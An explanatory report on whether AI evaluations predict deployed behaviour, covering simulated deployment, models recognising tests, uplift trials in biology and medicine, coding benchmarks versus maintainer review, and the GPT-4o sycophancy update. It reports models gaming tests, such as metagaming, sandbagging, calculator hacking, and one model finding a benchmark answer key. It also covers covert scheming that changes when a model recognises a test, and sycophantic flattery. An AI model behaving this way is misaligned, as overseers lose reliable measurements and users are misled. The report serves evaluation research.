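The original trajectory also lets the simulator reproduce faults such as a lost connection. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A simulation in which every tool works perfectly could miss this misbehaviour.

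To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the additional sources, the judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. With all four sources, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The result shows that the simulated endings look real to this judge, but not that forecasts based on them are accurate. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 100 of every 100,000 real trajectories but only 10 of every 100,000 simulated ones, and the two sets are otherwise identical. The forecast would be too low by a factor of ten, yet even a perfect judge would pick the real ending in only 50.045% of pairs, barely better than chance, because nearly all pairs contain no misbehaviour.

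OpenAI's own results also support this. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. In tests before release, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, yet the judge could hardly tell the real endings from the simulated ones. Williams and colleagues had also alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds, so a different or more capable judge might notice signs that this one missed.

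Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks with simulated tools. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour in the replay were "just about" within the error bars of the real rates. This tests the rates themselves, which are what matters, but under favourable conditions. A model that replays its own work will often make the same tool calls again, and the simulator can then copy the recorded results. Williams and colleagues note that the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is when a developer most needs the simulation. OpenAI has published its forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no comparison with what the model later did when employees used it.

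The sample also includes only tasks for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. Employees working on such tasks may use the agent differently from outside customers.

### A step change in what a model can do

All of these experiments start from conversations or tasks that people had already brought to an earlier model, and the tool simulator imitated existing tools with records of past use. So none of them tests a large, sudden change in what a model can do or what it is connected to.

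If a developer gives a chat model access to users' bank accounts, for example, even a large, recent sample of past conversations won't contain requests for it to move money. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations to estimate rare failures, but they acknowledge that this doesn't work either if old conversations don't bring out the new behaviour.

The WildChat experiment comes closest to testing such a change, since ChatGPT gained many tools between 2023 and 2026. As expected, the simulation did worst on the behaviours most closely tied to tools, but the change of source makes this result hard to interpret. A developer with good records could run a cleaner experiment on the past launch of a major new tool. It would use only traffic from before the launch to forecast misbehaviour in the weeks after it, then compare the forecast with the recorded rates.

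## Experiments on models that recognise a test

Realistic inputs and tools don't guarantee an accurate forecast if the candidate model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a name and a definition to the resulting error. For a given behaviour and set of tasks,

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is the rate of the behaviour when the tasks look like a test and $P_D$ is the rate when the same tasks look like ordinary use. The definition makes no claim about consciousness. It requires only that the model's replies depend on whether the context looks like a test.

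### Why more of the same test data does not help

If a test lacks a kind of prompt that users send, the developer can add it. Adding prompts doesn't help if the model reacts to signs of testing, because the new prompts carry the same signs. Suppose a model falsifies records in 0.1% of runs that look like tests and 5% of runs that look like real use. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would measure the 0.1% rate more precisely, but the rate in real use would still be 50 times higher.

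Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal how much a model's behaviour differs between test-like and ordinary contexts. Their proof compares a model that shows a behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones ($ED$ = 1) with a model that shows it half the time in both ($ED$ = 0). Both models score 50% when the two contexts are weighted equally. Developers are often in a worse position, because all their runs may look like tests, and the average then contains no information about ordinary use.

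If the text, tools and settings are identical in testing and in use, the probability of each reply from a model is identical too. A model that behaves differently when tested must therefore be reacting to some cue in the input, such as an exam-like format. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from distribution shift because the model responds differently to the same task. It is still a distribution shift in the sense that the inputs differ, but testing itself causes the difference. Removing the cue can correct for this, but reweighting the test results can't if every test prompt contains the cue.

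### Detection, stated awareness and changed behaviour

Studies of evaluation awareness measure three different things: whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it mentions a test in its reasoning without being asked, and whether its behaviour changes. A model might identify every test when asked but never consider whether it is being tested while working on a task, or it might mention a test without changing its behaviour.

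In an early study of detection, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify transcripts as coming from evaluation or deployment. The best models did substantially better than chance, though *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the most accurate one scored below a simple human baseline.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied the internal activity of six models with public weights. It compared each model's activity on prompts that mentioned a real user with its activity on prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, and used the difference to build a *probe*, a formula that scores new prompts. In every model, the best probe separated real WildChat prompts from questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7. The two sets also differ in style and subject,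 so the probe may partly detect those differences.

The same models rarely mentioned a test, and a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Nor did the models reliably mention a test more often on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like, as the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19. A developer who counts only statements in the reasoning could therefore miss a distinction that exists inside the model.

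### GPT-5.2 in tests, simulations and real traffic

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with conventional tests and with simulated deployment, in which GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations. They measured detection by giving each finished transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether the transcript came from real use or an evaluation. They measured stated awareness by using a monitor to search the original model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

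They also measured *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, reasoning about whether hidden checks will run on the code is metagaming, even if the model never reasons about whether the situation is real.

| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
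| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

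Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

The detector separated conventional tests from real traffic almost perfectly. This puts the distance term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound at about 0.95 for predictors as flexible as the detector, so the bound allows almost any error. The detector's reasoning suggests it relied mainly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it classed as tests came from people trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

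These detection figures come from asking the detector a direct question about transcripts the model had already finished. They don't establish that GPT-5.2 was treating the task as a test while it worked.

The 26.8% for stated awareness is an average over 15 sets of scheming tests, and it depends heavily on one set, about sabotaging safety evaluations. GPT-5.2 stated that it was in a test in 43.68% of that set's runs. The set supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and about 97% of the statements, calculated from the published rates. Without it, the average would be about 1.8%, which is still roughly 100 times the rate in real traffic. In eight of the 15 sets, the monitor found no such statements, although the detector classed at least 99.66% of the transcripts in each as tests.

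The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, Reflection AI, makes a narrower version of this comparison. Reflection AI used a monitor to find statements of test awareness in the reasoning and replies of Beam, a model with public weights. Beam mentioned being tested about as often on the company's safety tests as on WildChat prompts, except in tests with jailbreaks. Reflection AI expected that exception because Beam sometimes points out that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which may help it resist. The monitor may therefore be counting recognition of an attack as recognition of a test.

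The comparison uses WildChat as a substitute for Beam's own traffic and does not measure detection. Reflection AI also cautions that a lack of statements about being tested isn't evidence that a model is unaware of the test. In a separate biology test, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. It found nothing that helped, but a search for "I am in a test" would not necessarily reveal this interest in grading.

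### Awareness that grew during training

A model can become more likely to say it is being tested even when nobody trains it on alignment tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an example in September 2025, in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*. They examined a stage of o3's training, before any safety training, in which OpenAI rewarded the model for succeeding at difficult tasks. During this stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

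OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looks more closely at the same training run. Stated awareness stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming rose on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a task where reasoning length hardly changed. A plausible explanation is that thinking about how a task is graded helps a model earn reward on many kinds of task.

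The relation between test results and behaviour in use may therefore change from one model generation to the next. Suppose an older model behaved the same in tests and in use, but its successor behaves better only in tests. A predictor fitted to older models cannot correct for this change, so it will overestimate how well the successor behaves in use.

The changes after that stage are harder to interpret. On a test that gives the model a reason to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time of o3's release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to distinguish these explanations. On a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly), metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions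 rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### Whether recognising a test changes what a model does

The sandbagging result is a reason not to assume that awareness always makes a model look safer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It can also misjudge the test's purpose. In OpenAI's example, a model recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the right answer is to follow a dangerous instruction.

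The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that adding reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions in their scheming tests, and removing it increased them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that in other experiments, when researchers changed a model's internal representation of being tested, its compliance with harmful requests also changed.

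Correlations are weaker evidence. Several studies have found that models refuse more often when they mention a test. But a crude request for something dangerous may lead a model both to suspect a test and to refuse, in which case it would have refused even without the suspicion. Williams and colleagues had a monitor judge how much GPT-5.2's stated awareness of being tested influenced its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in scheming tests and 0.0006 in real traffic. The monitor based these scores on the model's written reasoning, and the study had no comparison run in which the awareness was absent.

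Other experiments have found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) added and removed statements of test awareness in the reasoning of models with public weights, and that the answers changed only slightly if at all. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) measured the compliance gap, which is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it believes it is being observed and when it believes it is not. The gap was more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models, according to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026).

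These results don't necessarily conflict. The experiments used different models, and covert actions in a long scenario leave more room for strategy than a short answer does. Removing a sentence from the reasoning may also leave the model's internal recognition of the test intact, so recognition as a whole could have a larger effect than that change shows. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 models with public weights, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the developer measured.

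### Which claims survive

How much a model's recognition of a test weakens a developer's claim depends on the kind of claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by whether they still hold when a model behaves differently in tests and in use, though they report no new experiments. A claim that the model can do something still holds, because the model did it in the test. A claim about how often the model does something becomes weaker. A claim that a rate is below some limit can be false even though the test supports it.

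In an invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, which is below the limit of 10%. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, which is above the limit. A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore less exposed to this problem than one that finds good behaviour.

The scheme was applied to three published cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering difficult research questions when it worked out that they came from a benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. This took real skill, but the resulting scores don't measure how well the model would research an ordinary user's question, which has no answer key to find.

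Anthropic also tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognised a test. Signs of recognition appeared in about 26% of problems on a software benchmark and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Nobody measured whether the model's behaviour also differed between those settings, so Vishwarupe and colleagues leave open what effect recognition had on the two tests. In research on scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI, anti-scheming training reduced covert actions in tests, but removing the model's awareness of being tested brought some of them back. The improvement in tests therefore doesn't establish an equal improvement in use.

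### From matching awareness to matching behaviour

Simulated deployment nearly matched real traffic on all three measures that Williams and colleagues used for GPT-5.2. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 can help check whether a model's misbehaviour matches as well, because they include both stated awareness and other behaviours. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
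|---|---|---|---|
| Stated evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast a large fall in stated awareness to within a factor of 1.2, but it badly missed the rise in calculator hacking, probably because of a difference in software. Similar awareness rates therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour, because a forecast can also fail for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

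The inference has other weaknesses. The detector judged whether a transcript was a test, and it classified real and simulated conversations as tests about equally often. A detector trained to separate real from simulated conversations might find differences that this one missed. The average can also hide the few conversations that matter, as with the realism test for simulated tools. If a model recognised the simulation only in conversations where it would otherwise misbehave, the overall detection rate would barely change.

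It is still useful to find that simulated and real replies mention a test at similar rates, because the model recognising the simulation is then a less likely explanation for a wrong forecast. If 27% of simulated replies mentioned a test and almost no real ones did, the developer would have an obvious reason to distrust the simulation.

To conclude that a model behaves the same in tests and in use, a developer needs to measure its behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in test-like and ordinary contexts and comparing the results, then removing the suspected cues one at a time to find which matter. The grader must score both sets by the same standard. After release, the developer can compare the forecast with real traffic, as OpenAI did, which also reveals errors unrelated to test awareness.

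These comparisons are hardest for the most dangerous tasks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the test environment from suspicion caused by the task. Better tools and files can make the environment less suspicious. Suspicion of the task may be unavoidable, since a model that knows roughly how people use it could reasonably doubt that anyone would give it such a high-stakes job. Some tasks may have no ordinary version to compare with, in which case Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the claim about the model's behaviour in use undetermined.

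Two other approaches don't rely on what a model says about tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a model contrasting beliefs to measure how strongly it seeks reward. Reflection AI has put the model Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, with outside limits on spending, and plans to turn selected moments into scenarios it can replay many times. Beam's decisions have consequences because the business is real, but running it covers only a small part of how people use the model.

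### How far a good result should change a developer's mind

OpenAI cites an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as evidence that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. If so, developers should give good results from such evaluations less weight than they seem to deserve. The more often a model that behaves badly in use would pass the same test, the less weight a good result deserves.

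In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model behaves well in use. A model that behaves well in use passes the test 95% of the time. A model that behaves badly in use always passes if it recognises the test, and passes 10% of the time if it doesn't. The table shows the developer's confidence that the model behaves well in use after it passes. The last column assumes a test so large that a badly behaved model passes only if it recognises the test.

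| Badly behaved models that recognise the test | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after passing a much larger test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% |
| Half | 63% | 66% |
| All | 49% | 49% |

Enlarging the test removes the remaining doubt when no model recognises it, but adds only three percentage points when half of the badly behaved models do. In the second case, the developer would gain far more from making the test harder to recognise.

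The main reply is that the middle and bottom rows may describe few current models. Knecht and colleagues found only small effects, and 20 of 25 models showed no noticeable compliance gap, which suggests that many models behave much the same whether or not they recognise a test. A developer can't assume that its own model is one of them, however, because that evidence comes partly from models with public weights, and in the covert-action experiments models did behave differently when they recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that acted on this doubt, declining to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

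## Trials and field studies with people

A model's test scores may not predict its effects, even if it behaves the same way in testing and in use, because they leave out the person using it. That person has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the advice. Researchers can measure the effects with people included by running a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who works with the model and who works without it. They call how much better the group with the model does *uplift*.

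### How a trial measures uplift

In the earlier equation for expected attacks, $H = N\,b\,(s_1 - s_0)$, a question test bears only on $s_1$, the chance of success with the model's help. A trial also measures success without it, $s_0$, and so estimates the whole difference on a stand-in task:

$$\widehat{s_1 - s_0} = \frac{\text{successes with the model}}{\text{people with the model}} - \frac{\text{successes without it}}{\text{people without it}}$$

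People who choose to use a model may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't, so ordinary usage data can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the person. If a trial instead decides at random who uses the model, the groups differ only by chance, and those differences tend to be smaller when the groups are larger.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems. The models helped on seven, but on the eighth, a virology design exercise, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the published paper that describes the method, so those without models didn't have to do the hardest search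 themselves.

A trial is closer to deployment than a question set because people write the prompts and act on the replies. But the participants are paid volunteers with no wish to cause harm, and they work set hours with supplied equipment. A trial doesn't estimate $N$, the number of people who would attempt an attack, and it estimates $b$, the share who get help past the safeguards, only if the safeguards are switched on.

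### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use models.

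Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. To pass the cell-culture task, for instance, a participant had to keep cells growing through three rounds, with at least 85% of them alive in the last two. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

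Four people with access to models and five with only the internet completed all three core tasks. The team had assumed in its planning that the models would help a lot, and subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate forecasts) had predicted the same in a survey.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points |
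| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

### What the wide intervals allow

The trial had too few successes to estimate the ratio of the two success rates precisely. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The experts' forecast of 2.25 is inside that interval.

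Their forecast of a 15-point difference is much harder to defend. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 10 percentage points fewer successes with models to about 7 points more. The trial therefore limits how much these models could have helped novices like these under these conditions, which matters because expected harm depends on the difference. The limit is loose, though, since 7 more points would still roughly double a success rate of 6.6%.

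Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They allowed for differences in skill between participants and assumed that AI access has similar effects across the tasks, so each task's results inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people succeeded at a task with the internet alone, this would imply 28% with AI models, with an interval from 15% to 52%. They put the probability that AI models help at all at 85.5%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

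Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a person who never starts a task is counted as failing every step of it.

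*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair if "large" means very large. The team calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

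### What question tests of the same generation suggested

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One of the laboratory trial's organisers recalls this result in an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. At the time, nobody knew how far such scores would translate into help for novices doing laboratory work.

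Zhang and colleagues had people use models to answer test questions of the kind usually given to models directly. Participants used mostly the same generation of models as in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts working without models scored 22.2%. Across all the problems, they report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone.

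Comparing 4.16 directly with the laboratory estimate of 1.42 exaggerates the gap, because 4.16 is a ratio of *odds*. It corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. A high starting rate also limits how large a ratio can be. In the cell-culture task, 55.3% of the internet group passed, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with a model had passed. A real discrepancy remains, because the question results suggest that a novice with a model performs about as well as an expert, yet about 95% of novices with models didn't finish in the laboratory.

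Among biology studies, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest to showing that model scores tracked what people achieved. The models answered the questions well, and people who could consult them did much better on nearly all of the problem sets. However, the models' scores were a poor guide to how much people improved. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, but novices with models scored only 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The study also measured what people achieved with another test score, and only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions.

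The study gives some evidence about safeguards, which were off in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than if those participants had said they had no difficulty. The participants were also answering ordinary test questions, which a safeguard might well allow even if it would block an open request for a weapon.

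### Where the laboratory advice failed

One explanation for the poor laboratory results is that the work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation. It also fits the design of question tests, which end with an answer and involve no laboratory work.

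But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit that explanation well. Growing cells without contaminating them is a classic tacit skill, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a model, and this was also the task where models seemed to help most. Participants did much worse at molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty is in planning, such as choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents. The models often suggested the wrong ones. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

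In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to Homeland Security Newswire, a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND similarly found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the novices' only obstacle.

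If a model suggests the wrong reagent, an expert may spot the error, but a novice probably won't and may not know what to ask next. Experts wrote the questions in the virology test, using technical language and selecting the relevant facts, so the test didn't reflect a novice's work in framing the problem or inability to check the answer. Some participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells might have helped a model to diagnose them. But neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have helped much.

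### Why 2026 models could give a different result

GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28 of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Models have since improved on the same questions. According to Hindustan Times, the latest ones score between 55% and 61% on the virology test without human help.

If wrong advice was the main obstacle in cloning, a model that makes fewer mistakes could raise completion substantially, and the gain might be sudden. In a hypothetical task that requires five correct decisions, with independent errors, raising the accuracy of the advice from 60% to 90% per decision would raise the success rate from 8% to 59%. If manual skill was the main obstacle, better advice would help less. Hong and colleagues warn that their result isn't a worst-case estimate, and that tools built around the models, or novices more used to working with them, could also increase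 uplift.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The METR essay explains why trials lag behind model releases. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, whereas a developer usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check how informative the quicker question tests are. If a trial gave a bad result, a developer could then tighten safeguards, but only on models it still controls, which excludes those with public weights.

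A predictor needs a lot of data, and such a programme would supply it slowly. A trial in which participants switch freely between models gives only one case of how test scores relate to uplift, so at two trials a year, ten cases would take five years. Assigning participants to different models would give more cases per trial, but each would be based on fewer people, and 153 participants were already too few.

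### Medical advice from chatbots

People using a model can do worse than its test score suggests even when the model answers correctly. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave members of the public descriptions of medical cases and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would. When given the same cases directly, the models named relevant conditions far more often than the people using them did, and those people did no better than the control group.

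People left out details that the model needed, and when a model did mention a relevant condition, they often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. A medical exam question already contains the details, and the answer only has to satisfy a grader.

Bean and colleagues also tried simulated users, with another model playing the patient, but these didn't predict the failures of real users. This matters for any evaluation that uses a model to play the user. A model given a case description has all the facts and may report them more completely than a worried person would.

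The product around a model can make up for some of what users leave out. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested this on Google's health app, in a trial offered to 5,960 adults in the United States. The trial randomly assigned participants to either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions that led them through the steps of preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated the structured versions more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances than the plain chatbot, and about equally safe. People who used the structured versions also more often felt ready for the appointment and confident about what to ask.

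Here expert scores and users' reports agreed. But unlike a question test, the clinicians' ratings reflected whatever patients had left out, because they were based on conversations with real patients. Participants answered the survey straight after the conversation, so it measured how prepared they felt, not whether their appointments went better.

### Code that passes its tests

The comparison is cleaner in software, because researchers can judge the same piece of a model's work in two ways. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a *patch*, a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether it works. On a real project, a *maintainer* also reads the patch and decides whether to accept it.

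In a study of this difference, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect the reviewers' taste or mood. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

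Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and the maintainers would not have accepted about half the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the problem.

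The gap varies between models, so a developer couldn't correct for it by subtracting 24 points from every score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also judged more of its passing patches functionally wrong. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the automated tests don't measure. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. METR also found signs that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than automated ones, but the difference largely disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

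Automated tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI points out that project tests often check for one specific change and can reject a different solution that works. This happened for only one of the 27 problems in METR's sample, but in a sample this small the true share could be almost one in five. The study also gave each model a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers.

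### Developers' working time

A model can write acceptable patches without saving developers time. In an invented example, a task takes an hour by hand. With a model, the developer spends 10 minutes explaining the task and 15 minutes checking the result, then does the work by hand if the patch is unusable. If 40% of patches are usable, the average is 10 + 15 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 minutes, slightly longer than working without the model. If 80% are usable, the average is 37 minutes. A benchmark score of 40% would suggest a substantial ability, but at that rate the model saves this developer no time.

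METR ran a trial of this kind in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The result surprised METR and other experts because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems without help.

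In an update on its second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers in the table mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

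Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks similar, but it doesn't correct for the tasks developers held back.

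METR therefore thinks the true time savings are probably larger than its estimates. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives this some support. It estimated a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks that developers held back were mostly of the second kind, leaving them out would lower the average. Nobody can tell from the submitted tasks how large the effect was on the ones held back, and METR is redesigning the study.

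Records from real workplaces avoid the problem of refusals, but they have no comparison group. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under several economic models of how coding contributes to research, he calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that the same job takes no more lines. If AI models write twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done.

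## Reports of behaviour that testing did not foresee

In a trial, researchers decide beforehand which outcome to measure. Some of the best-documented failures of AI models involved outcomes that no test measured, and the main evidence about them comes from reports that developers and outside investigators wrote afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to make the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

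The update had passed several checks. Offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might do. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of real users tried the new version. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked the update.

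An A/B test has about the most stable background a developer can get before a full release, because the people, their requests and the product are all real. OpenAI's test was still misleading because it measured approval, and people may well give a reply a thumbs-up because it flatters them. OpenAI had also added users' ratings as a reward signal when it trained the update, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. So training had probably pushed the model towards replies that earn good ratings, and those ratings then counted in its favour in the A/B test.

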